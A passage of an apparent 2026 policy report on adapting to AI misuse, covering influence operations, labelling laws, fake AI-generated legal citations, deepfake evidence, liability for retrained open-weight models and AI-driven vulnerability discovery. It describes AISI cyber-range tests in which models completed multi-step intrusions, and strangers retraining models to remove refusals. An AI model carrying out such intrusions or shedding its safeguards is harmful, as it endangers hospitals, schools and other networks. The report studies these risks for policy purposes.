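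OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes two campaigns that got further. The Russian one, which OpenAI rated 5, ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. According to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had also posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. After a Polish report on one event, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera.

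AI contributed little to that success. The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and less often to produce fake material. Some of the reports may also be false. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*, the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, and OpenAI couldn't confirm all their claims.

The Iranian campaign used AI more directly to produce text for the public. Its operators invented seven journalists, placed nearly 100 articles about US-Iran tensions in about a dozen outlets, and posted comments on social media. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. The articles gained readers because real editors accepted them, while the comments got little engagement.

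OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes an attempt to harass the Chinese dissident Li Ying, in which ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him. Like Anthropic's reports on misuse, it can't cover people who run an open-weight model themselves.

### Checking the person as well as the text

The Iranian articles were published because editors didn't establish who had written them. At least one of the supposed Western journalists had a social media account whose public settings showed it was based in Iran.

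Wired made a similar mistake in 2025, when it published a feature by a freelancer calling herself Margaux Blanchard. Editors became suspicious when she couldn't provide the details the magazine needed to pay her. They ran the article through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably human-written. After examining the story more closely and corresponding further with the writer, the editors concluded that it was an AI fabrication, and Wired withdrew it. The magazine admitted that it had not properly fact-checked the piece.

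A video call, a reference from another editor or a phone call to someone quoted in the article would help expose a fraudster, whatever model they used. To verify a video, journalists look for the earliest copy, compare buildings and shadows with maps and satellite pictures, and contact the person who filmed it. These checks take time, which is a problem when a forgery appears days before an election. The checks may also make editors rely more on writers they already know. New freelancers would then lose work, as newcomers without a reputation did on Freelancer.com.

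### More than anyone can read

Some platforms receive so much AI-made material that they cannot check each item by hand. The music service Deezer announced in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. It labels these tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations. They account for only 1–3% of plays on the service. In 2025, up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent, which usually means that software plays a track repeatedly to collect royalties.

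The small share of plays doesn't prove that Deezer's policy works, since most new tracks by unknown musicians get few listeners anyway. But the policy suits the problem because musicians can still upload AI music and listeners can still choose it, while someone who uploads thousands of tracks can't rely on recommendations for an audience. Mistaking a human musician's work for AI would be serious, so Deezer needs a quick appeals process.

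In October 2026 arXiv, a preprint server where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and arXiv explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that its moderators were seeing more thin papers of narrow scope. Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose to 42,152 in October.

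Doubling in two years is about 3% growth a month, so October's 4.4% rise shows no sign of a slowdown. The cap affects only people who would otherwise submit three or more papers, and co-authors can take turns submitting. It may still have stopped a few very prolific submitters, though the total doesn't show whether it did. A limit per person divides moderators' attention more fairly, but it doesn't reduce their work if many more people each write one paper with AI.

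Amazon set a similar limit in 2023, allowing self-publishing authors three new titles a day. It also required them to tell the company about AI-generated text, but didn't pass that information on to readers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* points out that readers can then suspect any title of being AI-generated, including one that a person wrote unaided.

### Labelling laws

Governments have begun to require the marks that companies used to add voluntarily. In the European Union, labelling duties took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI, deepfakes must carry a label, and AI-generated content must carry a mark that software can read. Generators already on the market before that date had until 2 December to add the mark. More than 180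 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply.

AI-generated text on matters of public interest needs a label only if it has had no human review or editorial control, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary 'Code of Practice'* (2026). A newspaper that properly edits an AI-written article can therefore publish it unlabelled, which protects accurate reporting from the loss of trust that labels cause. Readers then depend on the editor to have checked the article.

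China's rules, in force since September 2025, require platforms to check each uploaded file for a hidden label and tell users whether it is confirmed, possible or suspected AI-generated content. California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, covers developers of AI generators with more than a million monthly users.

| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2026 | September 2025 | August 2026; 2027 for platforms |
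| Developer's duty | A mark that software can read | A visible label and a hidden one | A hidden mark, an optional visible one and a free detection tool |
| Who informs the public | Whoever publishes a deepfake professionally | Platforms and the people who upload | Large platforms, by showing provenance data |
| Open-weight generators | The developer must still add marks | Nobody may maliciously remove a label | From 2027, websites may not knowingly offer generators that add no marks |

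California goes furthest in regulating open-weight generators, because its rule for websites covers those that offer weights for download. Developers must also revoke the licence of anyone they know has removed the marking function. Neither measure affects a copy already on a forger's computer. The European labelling duty exempts personal, non-professional use of AI, so an individual forger may be subject only to other laws, such as those on fraud or defamation.

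California has had less success with rules on what people may post. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two state laws against deceptive election deepfakes, one of them on free-speech grounds.

### The ban on nudification apps

On 2 December 2026 the European Union began applying a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban followed an outcry over such images from the chatbot Grok. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that the ban should not stop developers from building the technical ability to generate images. The ban restricts which systems they may offer and how people may use them.

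A developer may not sell or release a system intended for this purpose. A general image generator is also illegal if it lacks adequate safeguards and users can easily and repeatedly make it produce such images. A business that uses a lawful generator breaks the rule only if it sets out to make the forbidden material. For pictures of adults, the ban covers realistic images of identifiable people, but not cartoons, medical images or anything the person has explicitly agreed to.

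The ban is partly adaptation, since it punishes a use, and partly restriction, since it keeps some products off the market. For open-weight models, much depends on how easily users can remove the safeguards. Under the regulation, a developer is responsible for abuse that needs no "significant technical modification", and open-source release is a factor in which corrections count as reasonable. Retraining a model on pictures of one victim is inexpensive but may still count as a significant modification. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

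Violators of the EU ban on sexualized deepfakes risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies. But on the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, and 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments.

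The European Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they prevent nudification apps from spreading on their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. App stores are often the main way people find these apps. Removing an app from the stores won't stop someone who can run an image model at home, but it will stop many people who can't, including schoolchildren who want to use it on a classmate's photograph.

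## How courts and liability law have adapted

Judges have to rule on doubtful recordings, often between two people who swear to opposite things, while editors can decline to publish them. Unlike schools and newspapers, courts also hear claims for compensation from people who believe an AI model has harmed them, and the prospect of paying it may change which models developers release.

### Invented citations

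In 2023, two New York lawyers representing a passenger in an injury case against the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the judge questioned the citations, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

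Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, has collected such cases since April 2023. His *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on made-up material from an AI model. The other counts below come from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025), The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Sugar (2026) in *A Spoonful Of Sugar*, and the legal software company Vaquill (2026).

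| Date | Cases in the database | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 129 | The Decoder |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| June 2026 | 1,600 | The Straits Times |
| 11 August 2026 | 1,870 | Sugar |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |

The database grew by three to four cases a day in the year to May 2026, and by about five a day after that. Some of the growth may come from better reporting, since readers send in cases and lawyers now know what to look for. The count also omits fakes that nobody noticed.

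Judges have become much harsher toward lawyers who file fake citations generated by AI. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which 14 of the 60 decisions cited in a brief did not exist. The lawyer had AI review the brief three times but did not check the citations himself, and his reply to the judge's questions contained another fake. In February 2026 the judge entered judgment against his client without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had reported him. An Illinois court fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. Another court had already sanctioned the partner for fake citations, and she had published a warning about using AI without checking it.

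Penalties have not visibly reduced the number of cases involving fake citations. They may deter lawyers more than people who represent themselves, who have no licence to lose. But a fake citation is much easier to expose than a forged video, because anyone can look the case up. Distorted quotations from real cases take longer to find. The output of specialist software also needs checking. A 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that leading legal research tools produced fabricated information 17–33% of the time.

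By August 2026, courts had issued 797 orders on the use of AI in filings, according to Sugar. One American state now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Committee papers for the federal courts advised against adding an AI certificate to Rule 11, which already makes lawyers answerable for what they sign. That advice is sensible, because a lawyer who ignores the existing duty is likely to ignore the certificate too. Courts could do more by using software to check the citations in every filing, and Charlotin has built a tool that does this.

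### Whether a recording is genuine

Suppose a tenant sues her landlord and offers a voicemail in which he threatens her. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a), she needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what she claims. Her testimony that she recognizes his voice is usually enough. The judge then admits the recording, and the jury decides whether to believe it. This low standard made sense when few people could imitate a voice well. Now someone else could send the tenant a message in a clone of the landlord's voice, and she could honestly but mistakenly testify that it was his.

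Proposed Rule 707 addresses a different problem: evidence that a party openly presents as the work of AI, such as a facial recognition match offered by an employee who ran the system but doesn't know how it works. An expert who gave the same opinion would have to show that it rested on sufficient data and reliable methods. Rule 707 would apply that test to AI output offered without an expert, which might otherwise avoid it.

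The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes for the federal courts, revised the proposal in May after mixed public comments. The new version would normally require an expert to explain the system, but a judge could accept other proof, such as validation studies, in exceptional cases. Critics quoted in National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) fear that paying for experts would disadvantage poorer litigants. The committee did not send the revised version out for comment. In October it consulted technical experts, who struggled to distinguish AI from ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

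Rule 707 would not help the landlord, because the tenant doesn't present the voicemail as AI output. The committee has a separate working draft for deepfakes, Rule 901(c). The landlord would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated the message, such as phone records showing no such call. The tenant would then have to convince the judge that the message was more likely than not genuine, and recognising the landlord's voice would ordinarily no longer be enough.

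The landlord's initial burden limits the liar's dividend, since merely calling the evidence a deepfake would not force the tenant to pay for an expert. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* (2026) reports that most federal judges would already reject such an unsupported objection. But the burden could also defeat a truthful landlord who can't afford an expert.

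The committee has not published this draft for comment either, partly because only 15 of 931 judges surveyed reported dealing with a deepfake issue. The survey is weak evidence that forgeries are rare, because judges can't report forgeries that nobody detected. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* (2026) reports that most of the judges favoured a rule. The committee wants a finished text in reserve so that it can act without delay, but the text would still have to go through public comment, the Supreme Court and Congress.

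Ontario may move sooner. Its rules committee has sent the attorney general a proposal that includes a procedure for challenging AI-generated or altered evidence, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

### What a claimant has to prove

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* points out that no American statute gives software a general exemption from liability. People harmed by a model can therefore sue under tort law, the old rules on compensation for injuries. How much they must prove depends on the kind of claim.

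| Claim | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and broke it by acting carelessly, and this caused foreseeable damage |
| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the damage |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity, such as blasting | The activity caused the damage, however careful the defendant was |

The leading American cases concern closed chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let most of the lawsuit go ahead in 2025. That August, parents in California sued OpenAI over their teenage son's suicide in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Another lawsuit, described in Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026), alleges that ChatGPT intensified a man's delusions before a murder-suicide.

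Many of these claimants rely on product liability, which does not require them to prove that the company was careless. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* objects that no developer can review every answer, so broad liability would push companies to stop their models from discussing whole subjects. In all these cases, one company built the model, ran it and could have changed it, so the cases do not settle how liability applies when someone else changes the model and runs it elsewhere.

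### Four possible defendants

Suppose a company publishes a model that refuses to help with hacking. A stranger retrains it to stop refusing and posts the new version on a hosting site. A criminal downloads it and uses it to shut down a clinic's computers. The clinic loses $2 million, and a patient suffers lasting injury because treatment comes too late.

| Possible defendant | Can the victims find them? | Can they pay? | Main legal difficulty |
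|---|---|---|---|
| User | Rarely | Rarely | Little, since the attack was deliberate |
| Modifier | Sometimes, through the host's records | Rarely | Proving that the retraining made the attack possible |
| Host | Yes | Often | Laws that protect websites from liability for what users post |
| Original developer | Yes | Often, if a court can reach its money | Two other people acted after the release |

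Victims will probably sue the developer, because the two people most to blame are the hardest to find and the least able to pay. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) predicted that such a lawsuit would fail even after a pandemic, because the unknown person who had modified the model would be held responsible. A report excerpted by barnoldlaw (2024) is less certain, and suggests that some American courts may refuse to hold developers responsible for misuse they could foresee, and that states may disagree, as they do about guns.

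A developer's liability depends largely on whether a later crime breaks the chain of causation. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a sophisticated user's malicious request may break it, but that a developer who carelessly made a tool easy to exploit might still share liability. In the clinic's case, the developer could hardly claim to be surprised by the retraining, since users have stripped the safeguards from thousands of open models.

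To win a negligence claim, the victims would also have to show what a careful developer would have done. Developers now know how to test a deliberately dangerous version of a model before release, so a company that skipped the test would look careless, while one that ran it and found little danger before publishing would have a good defence. Abungu (2026) wants courts to use clear rules that favour claimants when deciding whether developers owe a duty, and to examine the facts closely only when deciding whether the developer was careless and how far its liability should extend. The patient would have a better case than the clinic, because courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss.

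Giving a model away would not by itself protect its developer from liability. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, traces the belief that it would to the doctrine of charitable immunity, which once shielded charities from lawsuits but which courts have discredited. Wu, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, proposes an exemption for non-commercial, fully open-source AI to encourage it, but accepts that this may increase misuse.

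Other scholars would place more responsibility on the modifier. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) argues that liability should fall first on whoever adapts an open model for a purpose, and that developers should avoid liability only if they disclose enough about the model's inputs. Zhang, in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, would treat retraining as a separate source of liability because it changes what a model can do. Both proposals work well when a business adapts a model for its customers, but the clinic would recover nothing under either if the modifier is anonymous.

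### What each rule does to the decision to release

Holding developers liable can restrict access to a model, since a company that expects to pay damages may keep its weights private, whereas suing a user does not restrict the model itself.

An example with invented figures shows how the rules differ. Releasing a model would earn its developer $2 million and benefit the public by $20 million. It would also carry a 5% chance of an attack that costs the victims $100 million, an expected harm of $5 million. Filtering the training data would cost the developer $1 million and lower the chance of an attack to 2%, cutting the expected harm to $2 million. Filtering is therefore worthwhile, and so is releasing the filtered model.

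| Rule | Does the developer filter? | Its expected gain from release | Does it release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the untraceable modifier is liable | No | $2 million | Yes |
| Negligence | Yes, since it then owes nothing | $2m − $1m = $1 million | Yes |
| Strict liability | Yes | $2m − $1m − $2m = −$1 million | No |
| Strict liability, but the developer has only $10 million | No | $2m − 5% of $10m = $1.5 million | Yes |

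Strict liability can block a beneficial open-weight release because the developer would pay for all the harm but receive little of the benefit. A closed developer could raise its prices to cover the risk, but a company that gives its weights away cannot. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prefers negligence partly because it takes better account of benefits to other people. According to an abstract on The ALI Adviser, only negligence is broad enough to cover open-source release and poorly protected weights.

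The last row shows a weakness of any liability rule. A developer that can't pay for the harm has little reason to prevent it, and the developer in that row would skip the filter under negligence too. A law could require such developers to carry insurance, though an insurer would find it hard to set a premium for a model it can't monitor.

Product liability falls between negligence and strict liability. If a court calls a model defective only when a safer design was practical, the developer has roughly the same incentives as under negligence. If the court asks only whether the model was as safe as people expect, the result is closer to strict liability.

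### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so a model already published, such as Kimi K3, stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it.

A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the Directive makes this easier. If a company withholds relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume a defect unless the company proves otherwise. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. A disclaimer in a licence can't remove an injured person's rights.

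Only individuals can receive compensation, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost personal data. The patient could therefore claim, but the clinic could not.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that posts a model on a public repository is probably exempt. Companies are less clearly exempt, because under the Directive's recitals software is commercial if the supplier takes payment or uses people's data for most purposes other than improving the software, and even free products can be commercial. A company that publishes weights to attract customers for its paid service could therefore be liable. A business that builds an exempt model into its own product is liable for the model's defects.

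Under the Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer only if they supply it commercially, so the stranger who posted the retrained model for free would probably not be liable under it. The original developer could argue that the defect appeared after release, when it no longer controlled the model. The developer of a closed model would find that argument harder to make, because it remains responsible for updates as long as it can supply them. Developers may thus reduce their liability by giving up control. The patient's best answer would be that the model was defective from the start because anyone could cheaply remove its safeguards. A third party's crime does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defect, but no court has yet decided whether removable safeguards count as a defect.

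Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that only Hungary had done so by June. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Britain is further behind, as its Law Commission only proposed treating software and AI as products in October and expects to report in late 2027 (Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026)).

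The clinic might have gained more from the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 to ease the burden of proof in fault-based lawsuits, including those brought by businesses. The Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025. In *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, Micallef Grimaud (2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a shift from compensation after harm towards compliance in advance.

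American legislators have not agreed on whether to expand or limit AI developers' liability. In 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over AI systems as defective products under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits over errors made when professionals use their models, provided the developers publish details of those models. States have acted on narrower points, such as a Connecticut law that stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Frankel (2026) in *AI Reporter*.

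### Copyright as a test

Copyright law shows how far an existing law can shape AI development. In June 2025 a federal judge held that Anthropic could lawfully train models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. The company then agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, about $3,000 a book. The settlement gives developers a strong reason to pay for their data, but Anthropic did not have to withdraw any model.

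The main question, whether OpenAI's training was fair use, is still open. In November 2026, writers, academics and politicians were still filing opposing arguments about it in New York (Schliep, *More Amicus Briefs Flood NYT, OpenAI Copyright Case*, 2026). Another judge let authors pursue important claims against Nvidia (Mondaq's *AI Reporter*, 2026).

Lawsuits can also force developers to disclose information that no disclosure law has obtained. According to *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* (Atkins, 2026), a judge called Meta's disclosure "rather fanciful" when the company named only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. But the risk of such lawsuits also gives developers a reason to reveal as little as possible before they are sued.

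### Paying afterwards or asking first

Liability has a major advantage over licensing and pre-release testing because nobody has to predict the harm. Amodei's proposed tests would cover four risks, which do not include a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicide, but families could sue over such a case without waiting for a new law.

Liability is a much weaker deterrent against a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $10 billion publishes a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment is at most $10 million, or 1% of the expected harm. Liability therefore gives it no reason to spend more than $10 million on preventing the damage. Compensation also comes too late for people who have died.

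Ramakrishnan also argues that fear of lawsuits may discourage the research on which everyone else depends, because a developer that investigates a new danger creates documents that a claimant could later use against it. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also considers liability unsuitable for governing frontier development, though useful where businesses deploy AI. It argues that judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first safety standards, and that the industry would be uncertain about its duties until they had done so.

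Safety rules that apply before release can make later liability claims easier to decide. Under the EU Directive, a court presumes a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that government guidance, even if voluntary, could affect how courts judge whether a developer took reasonable care. It also suggests that governments encourage hosting sites to set rules for people who modify models. This would be particularly useful when the developer is abroad and a court can't reach its money, because the host may be the only defendant who can be made to pay.

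## Whether defenders use the time that restriction buys

Legal damages can't help a patient who has already died, so much depends on what defenders do before an attack. A restriction that holds a capability back for four months prevents harm only if someone uses those months to repair software or stock respirators. Advocates of restriction cite hacking and engineered viruses more often than any other misuse, and the offence-defence balance (whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more) may be quite different for the two.

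### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or run widely used software. They were meant to find flaws in their own code before attackers had a model as good. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) values the initiative at more than $100 million. At first partners had to keep their findings inside the programme, but in May Anthropic let them share those findings with regulators, other developers and the public, according to Quartz (2026). In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

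Companies that own their code used the time well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Other companies used a weaker, publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

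Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and companies widely build into their products. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. Outside security firms check some of the model's findings before Anthropic reports them, and others go straight to the maintainers. A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives the totals as of 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
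|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted fewer fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings one by one. His November review found 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* had already reported a gap in September, with 421 fixes on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. Even by Anthropic's higher count, maintainers have fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

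Between September and November, the models produced 11,813 new findings, while the dashboard's count of fixes rose by 208. At that pace, maintainers would need about three and a half years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws that remain unfixed, even if Anthropic sent no more.

The backlog of dangerous flaws is smaller than these totals suggest. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. But maintainers have to read false reports before rejecting them, which leaves less time for repairs. By May, when a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

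### More flaws, and the same share exploited

Glasswing accounts for a small part of the vulnerabilities people are finding. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 of the 93,450 entries added in 2026 to CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

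Even if the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stays at about 1,400 per 100,000, they exploit twice as many when the total doubles. That share also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws Anthropic is credited with finding. Garrity infers that the company exaggerated the danger. The low count could also mean that defenders repaired the flaws in time, and it is consistent with both explanations.

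Anthropic itself now expects defenders to have a shorter head start. From January 2027 it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, because other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws (Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026)). Secrecy protects users only while attackers don't know about a flaw, so once attackers are likely to find it anyway, a warning helps users more. The company will negotiate longer deadlines for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, where users most need protection.

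### AISI's simulated networks

AISI tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks, called cyber ranges. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that an OpenAI model then became the second to complete one of AISI's ranges, so Anthropic's lead was short.

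| 2026 | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones, a small company network | Mythos Preview completed it |
| April | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Mythos Preview failed, stuck in the ordinary computer network |
| May | Both | A newer Mythos Preview completed them in 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol never did |

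The May results come from Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026), and the December results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Zero Energy was much harder than the earlier ranges because its builders had not planted a way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to obtain the stored password data for the research division's chief administrator account. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra did, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

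Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards and an important Windows protection for passwords were off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Nobody was monitoring the network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned against concluding that AI could evade a capable security team, and Hugging Face's team did catch its AI intruders in July.

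But a small hospital or school often has nobody watching its network at night. The NCSC also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind on cyber skills, one could solve Zero Energy by the summer of 2027, and its users could remove any safeguards. Attackers are already using AI against large institutions. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

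### Why repairs reach hospitals late

A maintainer's patch protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it, and Anthropic's dashboard doesn't count installations. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. American federal agencies were ordered to fix one flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint that attackers were exploiting within three days, *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports. The order doesn't bind private hospitals or school districts.

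Many of these organisations would struggle to comply anyway. A hospital may have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to adapt and approve an update, then find an hour when no patient needs the scanner. A water company has to test an update first because a faulty one could stop the pumps, and suppliers may no longer support some of its older equipment. A school district may have only a few technicians for thousands of laptops. AI can cut the time it takes to find a flaw to minutes without making these updates much faster to install.

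Some defences don't require fixing flaws one at a time. The NCSC advises taking old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. Developers can also remove code that strangers have no need to reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a change to OpenSSH, a program for remote access, that put about 20% of its code out of reach of people who haven't logged in. This protects users against undiscovered flaws in that code.

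In a machine-checked proof, programmers state a property, such as that a program never writes outside its own memory, and software verifies a mathematical argument that the code always has it. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it found (Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). A proof covers only the stated property, and users such as hospitals must still install the proven version. Over many years, though, proofs favour defenders, because attackers cannot exploit flaws that a proof has ruled out.

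### Who would pay for the repairs

The outstanding repairs would cost little compared with the sums already involved. If each of the 4,458 outstanding reports took one programmer two full weeks, the work would take about 190 person-years and cost roughly $37 million, assuming $200,000 per person-year. That estimate is probably too high, since many reports are false or minor. New maintainers would need time to learn the code, but funding could let existing ones work on it full time.

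Anthropic offers free scans to maintainers and partners with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers sort reports. But free scans produce more reports, so paying for repairs would now do more good. Software companies have a commercial reason to repair their own products but much less reason to pay a volunteer whose code their competitors also use.

Installing the repairs would cost far more. Congress had to create a $5 billion programme just to replace Huawei equipment, mostly at small carriers, and hospitals, schools and utilities have far more machines. Each pays the full cost of better security, but some of the benefit goes to patients, neighbours and other organisations on the same network, so they will tend to spend too little without public money or a legal duty.

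The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) says the Trump administration has proposed cutting the 2027 budget of CISA, the federal agency for civilian cyber defence, by $700 million. That is nearly 20 times the estimate for the maintainers' backlog. The essay argues that restricting models draws money and attention away from patching. The June executive order did promise defensive tools to rural hospitals and local utilities, but hospitals without staff to run the tools will get limited use from them.

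### An engineered virus

In biology, defenders can't send everyone a fix overnight. Amodei fears that a capable model would let attackers move much faster than defenders. His reply to the open-weights letter, published by Anthropic, cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, as evidence that defence takes years even in the best case.

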